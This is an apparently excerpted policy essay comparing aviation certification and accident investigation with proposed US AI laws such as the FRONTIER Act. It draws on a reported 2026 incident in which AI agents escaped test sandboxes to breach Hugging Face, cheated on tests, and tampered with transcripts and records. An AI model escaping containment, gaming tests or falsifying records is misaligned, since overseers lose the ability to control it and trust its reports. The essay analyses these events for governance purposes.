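Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. The law firm also lists more drastic bills, including one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal safety agency. Divided government makes it hard to predict which bills, if any, will become law.

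### A model without an operating envelope

An airliner's flight manual describes the conditions in which the certificate applies. A developer could not write an equivalent document for a general-purpose model because customers decide what to use it for and which tools to connect it to. Terms of service may forbid dangerous uses, but people who want to misuse a model will ignore those terms.

The American AI Security Act partly avoids this problem by limiting which hazards are tested instead of which uses. The NSA wouldn't need a list of everything customers might do with a model to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. This narrows the job sensibly, but a capability test measures only what the testers could get the model to do in 30 days. Someone may later find a better prompt or build better agent software around the approved model, which would then be able to do things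 the reviewers never saw.

Certification would transfer more easily to narrow products. Doctronic's prescription-renewal system in Utah could have something close to a flight manual, listing the drugs it may renew, the patients it may handle and the cases it must pass to a doctor. A regulator could test it at those limits. Most of the concern in Congress is about frontier models, though, and nobody can draw up such a list for them.

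A review before release would also come too late to prevent a failure during testing, such as the Hugging Face breach. The American AI Security Act, as MeriTalk describes it, ties the NSA's review to release or deployment. The FAA supervises test flights before certification, so an AI regulator modelled more closely on it might have to approve risky tests as well as products.

### No agreed failure rate

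The FAA's scale gives manufacturers a number and a unit, the flight hour, but AI has neither. Someone would first have to choose conversations, hours of agent activity or completed tasks as the unit. These are hard to compare, since a long-running agent may do more in one task than a chatbot does in a thousand conversations.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a standard. It uses the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. An auditor would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

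That standard is much looser than the FAA's. A manufacturer cannot excuse a one-in-a-million chance of losing the tail by showing how useful the aircraft would be. With AI, an optimistic estimate of the benefits could justify almost any risk, because some developers expect their models to help cure major diseases. Two careful auditors could also reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because the bill would let each propose its own benchmarks and metrics. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to approve these proposals and would set minimum requirements for assessments.

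Legislators could still set a maximum failure rate for AI models. Aviation's target also rested on a rough assumption, and it gave engineers something to design to. But that target started from a record of real accidents and hours flown, and it mostly concerned parts that break at random. An attacker who finds one prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can use it every time, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations would be a poor measure of that danger.

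### The arithmetic of a model update

Suppose a developer's model handles 100 million conversations a day and the developer replaces it every six weeks. Each version would handle 4.2 billion conversations. If a regulator wants no more than one expected serious failure per version, the highest acceptable rate is one in 4.2 billion conversations. These figures are invented to show what a test would involve.

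The 3/T rule would require the developer to run 12.6 billion test conversations without a serious failure. That equals 126 days of normal traffic, for a version due to last 42 days. At one cent per conversation, the tests would cost $126 million per update, or about $1.1 billion a year. The rule requires three times as much testing as the version will see in use, whatever the traffic. Computers can run tests faster than customers arrive, but the test conversations would still have to resemble real ones, including those from attackers, and something would have to check every answer for failures.

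The developer would need only three million tests, costing $30,000, to show that it met a looser target of less than one failure per million conversations. That rate would still permit 100 serious failures a day. Testing can therefore reveal common failures cheaply, but it can't show that very rare ones are rare enough. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about aircraft software.

An aircraft manufacturer can reuse evidence from an earlier version because its engineers can usually show which parts a change affects. If the old AI model had completed its 42 days without a serious failure, the developer would have a useful record but no reliable way to tell how much of it applied to the new model. Further training can change many of a model's internal parameters at once, with side effects like those OpenAI suspects its collaboration training had.

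If a developer finished a new version every 42 days and the NSA took 30 days to review each one, the next version would be ready 12 days after the review ended. If the NSA used the extension, the next version would be ready 18 days before the review ended. Four developers on this schedule would submit about 35 versions a year, and with 30-day reviews about three would be under review at any time.

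A well-staffed agency could probably manage three reviews at once. Deciding which updates need review would be harder. If every update did, developers would have a reason to make fewer and larger changes, and a fix for a newly discovered weakness might wait a month. Exempting safety fixes would avoid that delay, but a fix can introduce a new hazard. Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to correct a handling problem, and the system contributed to two fatal crashes.

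The FRONTIER Act's definition shows how hard it is to draw this line. A substantial modification is a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Further training that made a model more willing to break rules, without adding a feature, might not meet this definition unless regulators treated the result as a new model. The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write more precise criteria. Large developers would have longer to publish their safety frameworks, which would have to describe how they decide whether a change is substantial.

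### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have begun to address some of these problems for machine learning in aircraft. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA separates "learned" systems, whose training ended before they entered service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change during use. Engineers can test a learned system, give it a version number and send any later version through the normal process for approving changes. A learning system may no longer match the design the FAA approved after a month of flying, so somebody would have to check its safety continually.

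The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the same distinction in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them but excludes those that continue to learn in service. EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will work, called the operational design domain, and to show that the training data represent them. Applicants must also test the system on data not used in training, and monitor for conditions outside the domain once the system is in use.

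EASA calls this "learning assurance", and it supplements DO-178C because the older standard doesn't fit neural networks. Engineers can trace an ordinary requirement to particular lines of code, but no line of a neural network's code corresponds to "recognise a runway in rain". The guidance replaces some of that tracing with requirements on the data. In 2020 EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied a network that finds runways in camera images. Such a system has one job, and an engineer can list the runways, weather, light and angles of approach it has to handle.

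In the FAA's terms, most commercial language models are learned systems, because their parameters don't change while people use them. The problem is how often developers replace them. The term also fits agents with a lasting memory less clearly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face picked up new methods by reading one another's messages, even though nobody was retraining their models. A regulator that froze the model but didn't limit what its agents could remember or share would not have frozen their behaviour.

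### Auditing developers instead of models

If nobody can approve each model, a regulator could instead check how the developer works. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act for this reason. He argues that Congress should not write detailed technical standards into law, because the models and the best safety practices will change. Under the act, licensed auditors would assess whether each of the largest developers has a framework that reduces catastrophic risk when followed.

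Aviation offers more support for process audits than the type certificate might suggest. DO-178C largely checks how people write software, and the FAA accepts it because testing the finished program cannot show that it is safe. A process audit also suits frequent updates, since a developer's procedures for testing and containing models change more slowly than the models. An auditor with access to OpenAI's incident records last June might have asked why staff who knew about the agents' message board had let the tests continue. Under the bill, auditors would examine the risks of internal use as well as those of released models.

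The FRONTIER Act would give these auditors access to unredacted records, staff and systems. An auditor would have to report at least every six months, and could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would give auditors a reason to report problems in writing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that, under the earlier draft, auditors could also have to file a supplementary report if a model showed unexpected capabilities, and CAISI could order an extra audit after a substantial modification.

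States are moving in the same direction. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier AI, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

Process audits still differ from DO-178C in their standards, scope and timing. Under DO-178C, every applicant has to meet the same published objectives for a specific program before the FAA accepts that program. A FRONTIER Act auditor would assess the company against a plan the auditor had written, and the company could release a model during the assessment. With six weeks between versions, about four updates would go out between reports.

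The auditor's independence would also need watching, because the developer would choose the auditor. The auditor's staff would not work for the developer, which is an improvement on Boeing's arrangement. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report to Congress on whether auditors remain independent of the industry. The earlier draft would have protected auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited. That protection might attract firms to a risky new business, but it would remove one of the usual penalties for careless work and leave the risk of losing their licence as the main deterrent.

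The FRONTIER Act includes a power resembling the one the FAA used to ground the MAX. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. A final order, based on a written finding, could last 90 days and be renewed after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

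This remedy is faster and stronger than a recommendation, and it would not require the government to approve any model in advance. But the secretary would need evidence that the danger was imminent, and the FAA left the MAX flying for three months even though it had an official estimate of future crashes.

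## Learning from accidents when the system keeps changing

Accident investigation, incident reporting and certification all assume that engineers make a system safe by studying how it fails. Many of the certification rules for new aircraft, for example, came out of earlier crashes. This approach has worked well in aviation. According to LSE Review of Books, commercial aeroplanes had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, and the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Whether studying failures would work as well for AI depends on why it worked for aircraft.

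### Why airliners became reliable

John Downer, who teaches science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, offers an explanation in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He begins by noting that no test can show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, even though the critical systems of modern airliners appear to be about that reliable.

To build something that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand whatever might happen to it in 10,000 hours, including odd weather, corrosion and strange combinations of inputs. To make it fail ten times less often, they have to anticipate conditions that are ten times rarer. Downer argues in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that each step up in reliability makes it more likely that the calculations miss something nobody thought to test.

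More testing does not remove the problem, because testers must choose which real-world conditions to reproduce. If they choose wrongly, the same mistake may shape both the design and the test, and the design will pass. In 1988 a Boeing 737 flown by Aloha Airlines lost a large section of its fuselage over Hawaii. Boeing had pressurised and depressurised a section of 737 fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's intended life, without producing a major crack. But the test section was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had badly bonded joints and flew short hops in salt air. Tiny cracks along a row of its rivets joined up far faster than engineers had thought possible.

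Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, uses the term "epistemic accidents", and later "rational accidents", for failures that happen because people acted sensibly on a belief that turned out to be false. Nobody could have prevented such an accident the first time, but an investigation corrects the belief, so the same accident need not happen again. On this account, airliners became safe slowly, over tens of millions of flights, as engineers used each failure to find what their tests had missed.

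Learning from accidents in aviation depended on several conditions. Manufacturers kept to one basic kind of jetliner and delayed or gave up new materials and layouts that promised a commercial advantage. This "innovative restraint", as Downer calls it, meant that a lesson from one aircraft still applied to the next. The industry paid for research into its failures and close calls, and its members accepted findings of fault. Investigators also needed the wreckage. When a de Havilland Comet fell into the sea in 1954, they could not establish that metal fatigue had torn it open, and a second Comet broke up in the same way within four months.

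Downer is pessimistic about other technologies. Reactor builders can copy aviation's tests and paperwork but lack its decades of experience with failures in very similar machines. He thinks officials are wrong to trust tests and models alone to make a new hazardous technology extremely safe.

### Objections to Downer

One objection is that calling an accident unavoidable can excuse people who should have known better. Downer suggests that the 2011 Fukushima disaster was partly an epistemic accident. The plant's flood defences were too low because its designers underestimated the largest possible earthquake, and regulators used the same estimate to check the design. But Nöggerath, Geller and Gusiakov argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2011 that by the time of the accident the plant no longer reflected the best seismology. Downer concedes that this weakens his example if operators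 have a duty to keep up with the science.

The same question arises about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed much of it on NASA engineers who had grown used to abnormal behaviour in a booster seal. Downer replies that something is always slightly off in a complicated machine, and the engineers could not have known in advance which oddity mattered. The remedy is a better organisation if Vaughan is right, but if Downer is right, even a good organisation will fail to prevent some accidents.

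A different objection is that aircraft manufacturers have sometimes changed a great deal at once. Boeing's 787 entered service in 2011 with a fuselage and wings made largely of carbon-fibre composite, and no run of structural failures followed. Its new lithium-ion batteries did worse. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two did so within two weeks in January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown under 100,000 hours. The 787 is therefore evidence for both sides. Downer's book has a chapter on design stability that covers composites and Concorde, so he does not treat restraint as absolute. The 787 also kept most of the familiar layout, which limited how much its makers had to learn afresh.

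Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) raise a more basic problem in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, where they criticize older theories of accidents for confusing reliability with safety. A part can work exactly as its designers specified and still cause a crash, as the MCAS software on the 737 MAX did when it acted on data from a faulty sensor. Many AI failures look like this. An agent that cheats on a test may be reliably doing what training rewarded, so a low rate of malfunctions would be weak evidence that it is safe.

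### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Downer presents his theory as a companion to sociologist Charles Perrow's in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow studied technologies with "catastrophic potential", which, according to Ohio University's *Book Review*, means the ability to kill hundreds of people in one blow. He thought two features made some accidents inevitable. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways operators neither expect nor see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. By "normal" he meant inevitable rather than common, and he thought only a small minority of accidents were of this kind.

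His best-known example was the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, where a stuck valve, misleading instruments and reasonable human errors combined. Each event was ordinary, and any particular combination was very unlikely, but a vast number of combinations were possible. Downer points out that investigators learn little from such an accident, because everyone already knew that valves stick and the same sequence may never happen again. Epistemic accidents, by contrast, repeat until someone corrects the mistaken belief that caused them.

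Scholars of high-reliability organisations disagreed with Perrow's pessimism. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that ran dangerous operations with few disasters. They credited this record to relentless training, overlapping checks, attention to small errors and letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* gives the example of Captain Bryce McCormick, who was able to save American Airlines flight 96 in 1972 partly because he had asked for extra time in the simulator. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) draws a similar lesson from medicine, that "failure free operations require experience with failure".

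The two schools disagree about whether good organisation can make up for a dangerous structure. Perrow thought extra safeguards could add complexity. He also thought that tight coupling requires strict central control while complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, and that no organisation can do both well. His opponents answered that aircraft carrier crews do both by switching between routine and emergency ways of working.

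The debate between the two schools is hard to settle from accident records. A long run without a disaster may mean that an organisation is excellent or that its normal accident has not happened yet. Leveson and colleagues fault both schools for narrow definitions and ambiguity about their main concepts. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a critique that works through an aviation case, adds that complexity and coupling are lasting conditions, whereas an accident is an event that something still has to set off. An organisation may therefore be able to reduce the triggers. Vaughan (2023), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, counts air traffic control as a system that mostly gets things right. That description is fair despite the Washington collision, where the controllers were working with a helicopter route the FAA should have moved.

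Wei and Heim apply Perrow's normal accident theory to general-purpose AI and conclude that severe incidents are inevitable over time as systems grow more complex, so governments need incident reporting as well as checks before release. The July breach at Hugging Face resembles a normal accident in some ways. The contributing factors (impossible tasks, a shared server, exposed passwords and switched-off safeguards) were each fairly ordinary, and thousands of agents were interacting in ways nobody had planned.

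Even so, Downer's category probably fits better. The companies all mistakenly believed their test environments were isolated, and similar breaches occurred at several of them within a few months, which a one-in-a-billion coincidence would not explain. The case also fits the high-reliability school's account, because OpenAI's staff had about six weeks of warnings, and an aircraft carrier's crew would presumably have stopped the test. The staff's failure to act after the June alert was no longer a rational accident in Downer's sense.

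If this reading is right, investigators have something to learn from AI failures. They still have to learn it before the system changes.

### Inquiry time and release pace

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single index of model capabilities. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead on that index changed hands 17 times, about once every 50 days. The table compares that average interval with the time some inquiries took.

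| Inquiry | Time taken | Changes of leader at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB's urgent recommendations after the Washington collision | 37 days | Fewer than one |
| METR and Redwood's review, counted from the end of the Hugging Face attack | 44 days | About one |
| CSRB's Log4j review | About 5 months | Three |
| CSRB's Microsoft review | About 8 months | Five |
| NTSB's full report on the Washington collision | Almost a year | Seven |

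A year-long investigation of the leading AI model would end after the lead had changed about seven times. If recipients of the report then had 90 days to reply, as the Department of Transportation does, the lead would probably change once or twice more before they answered. Certifying a new aircraft design takes five to nine years, so a one-year inquiry into an airliner usually ends while the same aircraft are still flying.

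The count overstates the problem in one respect, because seven changes of leader do not mean seven new designs. The index measures what models can do, not how their developers build them. The lead can pass back and forth between two companies, and each new leader may share most of its code, training methods and test environments with its developer's previous model. Businesses also keep using older models.

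An investigator's findings about the model itself would still go out of date. Suppose a report found that a particular prompt made a model ignore its instructions. A year later, the developer would have retrained or replaced the model, and the prompt might no longer work. The new model might have the same weakness in a form the old test would miss. Downer notes that regulators could never fully define a "light modification" of an aircraft. AI developers would have even more room to argue that an old finding no longer applies.

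Defenders of the aviation model reply that the most useful findings concern testing, containment and logging, and still apply when the AI model changes. Any agent that can write files can pass messages through a shared software server. A recorder that agents can't tamper with will be useful whoever trains the next agent. The NTSB's record supports this. The agency has recommended cockpit displays of nearby aircraft since 2008, and the advice was still good in 2025, although airlines had renewed much of their fleets.

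This is the best answer to the problem of speed, but findings about containment also go out of date. A barrier that stopped last year's model may not stop a more capable one, so a recommendation to block a particular route will become obsolete sooner than one to assume that agents will look for a route. Record-keeping has a similar weakness. Sidhu and colleagues observe that if someone had drawn up a scheme for classifying incidents by technology before the transformer (the design behind today's language models), most incidents would now fall under "other". Revising the categories to keep up makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

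Investigators could also work faster. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues point out in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) that most inquiries in safety-critical industries take place inside airlines and hospitals, which each run hundreds or thousands a year and finish many in days or weeks. These internal inquiries look only at the organisation itself, though, and cannot easily examine the regulator or a supplier. An AI board could publish the facts and urgent advice within a month or so, and the full analysis later. The NTSB already does this after a major crash, but it can because it has custody of the wreckage from the first day.

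### Many copies of one flaw

Aircraft of the same type age at different rates. The Aloha 737 was one of the oldest in service and had flown an unusual number of short trips, so it became dangerous before most others. After it failed, engineers had time to inspect younger aircraft with the same joints. Copies of an AI model do not age this way. If the model has a flaw, every customer gets it on release day, and there is no older copy whose failure could reveal it earlier.

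Suppose a fault causes harm once in a million uses. In a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each making five flights a day, it would cause an accident about once every 200 days. If engineers needed six months to repair the fleet after the first accident, the chance of another in the meantime would be roughly 60 percent. In an AI model that handled 100 million conversations a day, the same fault would cause harm about 100 times a day. If the developer took ten days to notice and then withdrew the model at once, the fault would already have harmed about 1,000 people.

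The AI developer in this example learns much sooner, but only because many more people run into the fault. That may be tolerable if the harm is a wrong answer about a train timetable, but is much less so if it is advice to stop taking a medicine. Developers could recover some of aviation's advantage by releasing a model in stages, so that a few customers encounter its unexpected faults before everyone else does.

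Running several copies of a model to check one another would help less than it seems. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that regulators predict the benefits of redundancy imperfectly even in aircraft, where the duplicate parts are physically separate. Copies of a model will often make the same mistake for the same reason, and at Hugging Face they also persuaded one another to join in.

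However, developers can repair a model far more quickly than an airline can repair an aircraft. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or switch every customer to a corrected version within hours, whereas the 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. The company can also stop the harm by withdrawing the model before it knows the cause.

Withdrawing a faulty model has limits. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Withdrawal also hurts customers who depend on the model, so a company will hesitate when the evidence is weak. Above all, someone must first notice the fault. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. When the effects are spread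 thinly across many people, the developer may have to rely entirely on complaints from those harmed, who may not know that an AI system was responsible.

### Small failures as teachers

AI produces many failures that kill nobody, and the industry could in principle learn from these as aviation learned from crashes. The English health service collects more than two million safety reports a year, of which about 50,000 involve moderate or severe harm or death, according to Winfield and colleagues. If the AI industry studied its small failures as carefully, it might be able to learn without large ones.

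In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database. They accepted the criticism that press coverage seldom has enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same mistake. In 2023, the database's editors began tagging public responses from the companies involved, and only 5.8 percent of new incidents since then have had one.

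They contrast this with the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, which the NTSB investigated. The researcher Carl Macrae later identified 24 separate sources of risk from the reports on it, many of them organisational. One thoroughly investigated accident taught developers more than hundreds of press clippings could. Having many AI incidents is therefore no substitute for investigating them. Sidhu and colleagues also find that AI has no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses.

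### Accidents nobody can learn from

Aviation could learn from crashes because each one, however terrible, left the industry and its investigators in place. But if an AI model helped someone release a pathogen that killed millions of people, or a system permanently escaped human control, an investigation's findings would come too late to be of much use. Harvard Magazine raises the same difficulty about the high-reliability school with the question of what risk of thermonuclear war would be acceptable.

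Downer illustrates the problem with a case that doesn't involve AI. In the late 1990s a German company altered a common soil bacterium so that it turned plant waste into alcohol, which farmers could sell. The US Environmental Protection Agency's standard tests used sterile soil. When researchers in Oregon put the bacterium into living soil, wheat growing in it died within two weeks. One of them, Elaine Ingham, later warned that the bacterium could have spread worldwide and destroyed crops. Other scientists attacked her testimony, and she withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved field trials. Downer considers the danger at least plausible.

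An accident would eventually have revealed the flaw in the agency's tests, but the damage would have been enormous. Independent researchers found it first because they did not share the agency's assumption that soil life was irrelevant. When a harm would leave no chance to try again, outside testers with different assumptions may be more useful than accident investigators. They can still miss dangers, since they can only test what occurs to them.

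Near misses can help only if they resemble the catastrophe. The 1974 near miss outside Dulles was an almost perfect warning, because the crash six weeks later involved the same misunderstanding on the same approach. The Hugging Face breach resembles a loss of control in some ways, but the agents were only trying to score well on a test. Engineers can learn from it how agents leave a sandbox, but much less about a system that would hide its intentions well and resist being switched off.

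The near misses people see are also a biased sample. METR caught agents tampering with their transcripts because the attempts were small and obvious. A system skilled enough to cause a disaster would be better at avoiding notice, so the near misses that most resemble the disaster are the least likely to appear in any database. The record on biological weapons is thin for another reason. A blocked request shows only that a filter worked against that person on that day, and a more careful attacker might never trigger the filter.

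### Which AI harms meet the conditions

Learning from accidents works when the lesson still applies to the next version of the system, people can see and examine the failures, and society can absorb the first failure. AI harms vary a good deal in how well they meet these conditions.

| Harm | Example | Does the lesson last? | Can people see the failures? | Can society absorb the first one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
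| Errors by a narrow product | Doctronic's system in Utah renews a prescription that a doctor would have stopped | Yes, while the product stays much the same | Yes, if pharmacists and doctors report them | Yes |
| Containment failures | OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's servers | Mostly | Yes, with reliable logs | Yes, so far |
| Bad advice from a general chatbot | A chatbot gives harmful diet advice to someone with an eating disorder | Partly, since retraining may bring the fault back | Sometimes | Yes |
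| Deliberate misuse | Criminals use a model to write phishing emails to a power company | Not for long, because attackers adapt | Sometimes | Usually |
| Slow, scattered harm | A hiring tool marks down one group of applicants slightly at thousands of firms | Partly | Rarely, without statistics across firms | Yes |
| Mass casualties | A model helps someone to make and release a pathogen | Little chance to find out | Only some near misses | No |

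Narrow products and containment failures are the closest to aviation, and investigators could already do useful work on both. Customers could strengthen the case for investigating narrow products by refusing frequent updates. A hospital, for example, might insist on keeping one version of a system for several years, a small-scale form of what Downer calls innovative restraint. It would miss some improvements, but its record of failures would still apply to the system in use.

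The hiring tool and the pathogen fail different conditions. No single rejected applicant could show that anything had gone wrong, so there would be no accident to report, and an auditor comparing thousands of decisions would find the fault sooner than an accident board. With the pathogen, the safeguards would have to work the first time. A regulator could make that more likely by studying blocked requests, laboratory trials and breaches at other companies, but it would be relying on predictions from tests and models, which Downer thinks have never by themselves made anything as safe as an airliner.

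## What officials took from the analogy

Since the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, members of Congress have proposed investigators, reporting duties and pre-release reviews for AI. Together these cover much of what aviation has. In public, members have mostly justified the proposals by citing hacking and corporate secrecy, and have seldom mentioned aircraft.

Officials' private reasons are harder to establish. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" where senators met technology executives. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate released no comprehensive record of the discussions. Sponsors of bills may also have motives they don't state, so any account of what persuaded them is partly inference.

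### Interest before the breaches

Mitchell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, was arguing for a new regulatory body in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony on licensing. Schumer relied on a bipartisan working group instead. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, the group's 2024 report recommended that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards. Hickok and Rotenberg say the report contained little about guardrails. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, but Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy also did damage, because the press and the public had little chance to understand the proposals.

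By 2025 advocates were presenting aviation's methods as good for business. In April that year Dewey Murdick, then head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, urged Congress and the Trump administration to give AI a "flight data recorder". *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation* (Murdick and Vogel, 2025) proposed mandatory reporting of high-risk incidents alongside confidential voluntary reporting. Murdick and Vogel credited aviation's safety record for the trust of the nearly three million Americans who fly every day, most without knowing how investigators examine accidents. They argued that companies that track AI failures make better products, and suggested legal safe harbours and tax incentives to encourage reporting.

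The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, made a similar case that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Caroline Jeanmarie, its director of US AI governance, said that the government usually learns about AI failures from the media, "but aviation doesn't work that way". She wanted companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and to report near misses voluntarily.

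Jeanmarie also said that a well-designed system would reduce the risk of lawsuits, because participating companies could show they had acted reasonably. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought reporting might invite litigation, and that sweeping requirements would burden companies without producing much useful information. Both may be right about litigation, since a record of careful participation would help a company in court even if its frank reports did not.

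The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to Bloomberg Government's request for comment. The administration had already accepted part of the idea in its AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response practice, a much smaller step than creating a national database.

### First responses to the July breach

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled what became known as the "kill switch" bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, wrote that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to Crowell & Moring, developers would have to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, and the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after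 certain catastrophic incidents.

The closest aviation counterpart is the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. Such a power would probably have made little difference in July, because the attack was over before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and the breach might not have counted as catastrophic. Lieu also cited the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. The bill had not become law by early December, and Lieu plans to press for it in the new Congress.

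Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, emphasised different lessons. At a hearing in July, Obernolte said the breach "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and used it to argue for more resources for the testing centre. After Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on 30 July, Trahan wrote that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system" and called for hearings and action on their bill.

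Trahan and Obernolte had moved further apart by December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

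In September Trahan and Obernolte had still been among ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, who wrote to their leaders asking for urgent legislation. They said Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, the letter drew on METR and Redwood's review, including its findings on how many agents joined the attack and their attempts to falsify records. The review gave lawmakers an independent source to quote within three weeks.

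### What the companies asked for

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Its requests included testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to Business Standard. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the company also emailed congressional offices urging them to act. Hawley opened his inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in a letter dated the same day. He accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" and of being "reckless" in continuing its tests. A company under such scrutiny has good reason to look cooperative, and one national law might suit it better than many state laws, though neither motive makes the request insincere.

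Anthropic's request was more detailed. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in October the company was privately offering lawmakers a draft bill. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and meet the same casualty or damage threshold as California's SB 53.

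The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, perhaps because the federal government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

A federal reporting duty was still only a proposal in early December, though AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists it among the leading proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has put forward one of the more useful versions. Her framework would have developers promptly report events such as loss of control over an agent or the failure of a critical safeguard. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, these events would be reportable even if no one was injured.

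Australia's government also had a complaint. On 23 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had entered a statistics portal used by Services Australia, apparently in the June Medicare breach. The company learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it did not tell his government until 10 September, in an email to a general inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

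### The Senate talks

The most closely watched negotiations of the autumn involved Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans. According to LaCasse, people familiar with the talks told Semafor that the senators were motivated mainly by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. If those sources are right, an insider's warning moved the senators more than the breach did, whereas major aviation laws have usually followed crashes.

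The senators' ideas also came from elsewhere. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would make companies responsible for designing safe products and would involve the federal courts. Four days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) said the senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty of care is a general legal obligation, closer to the law on unsafe products than to the work of the NTSB. It somewhat resembles certification because the company would have to produce evidence, but demanding proof is not the same as approving a model before release.

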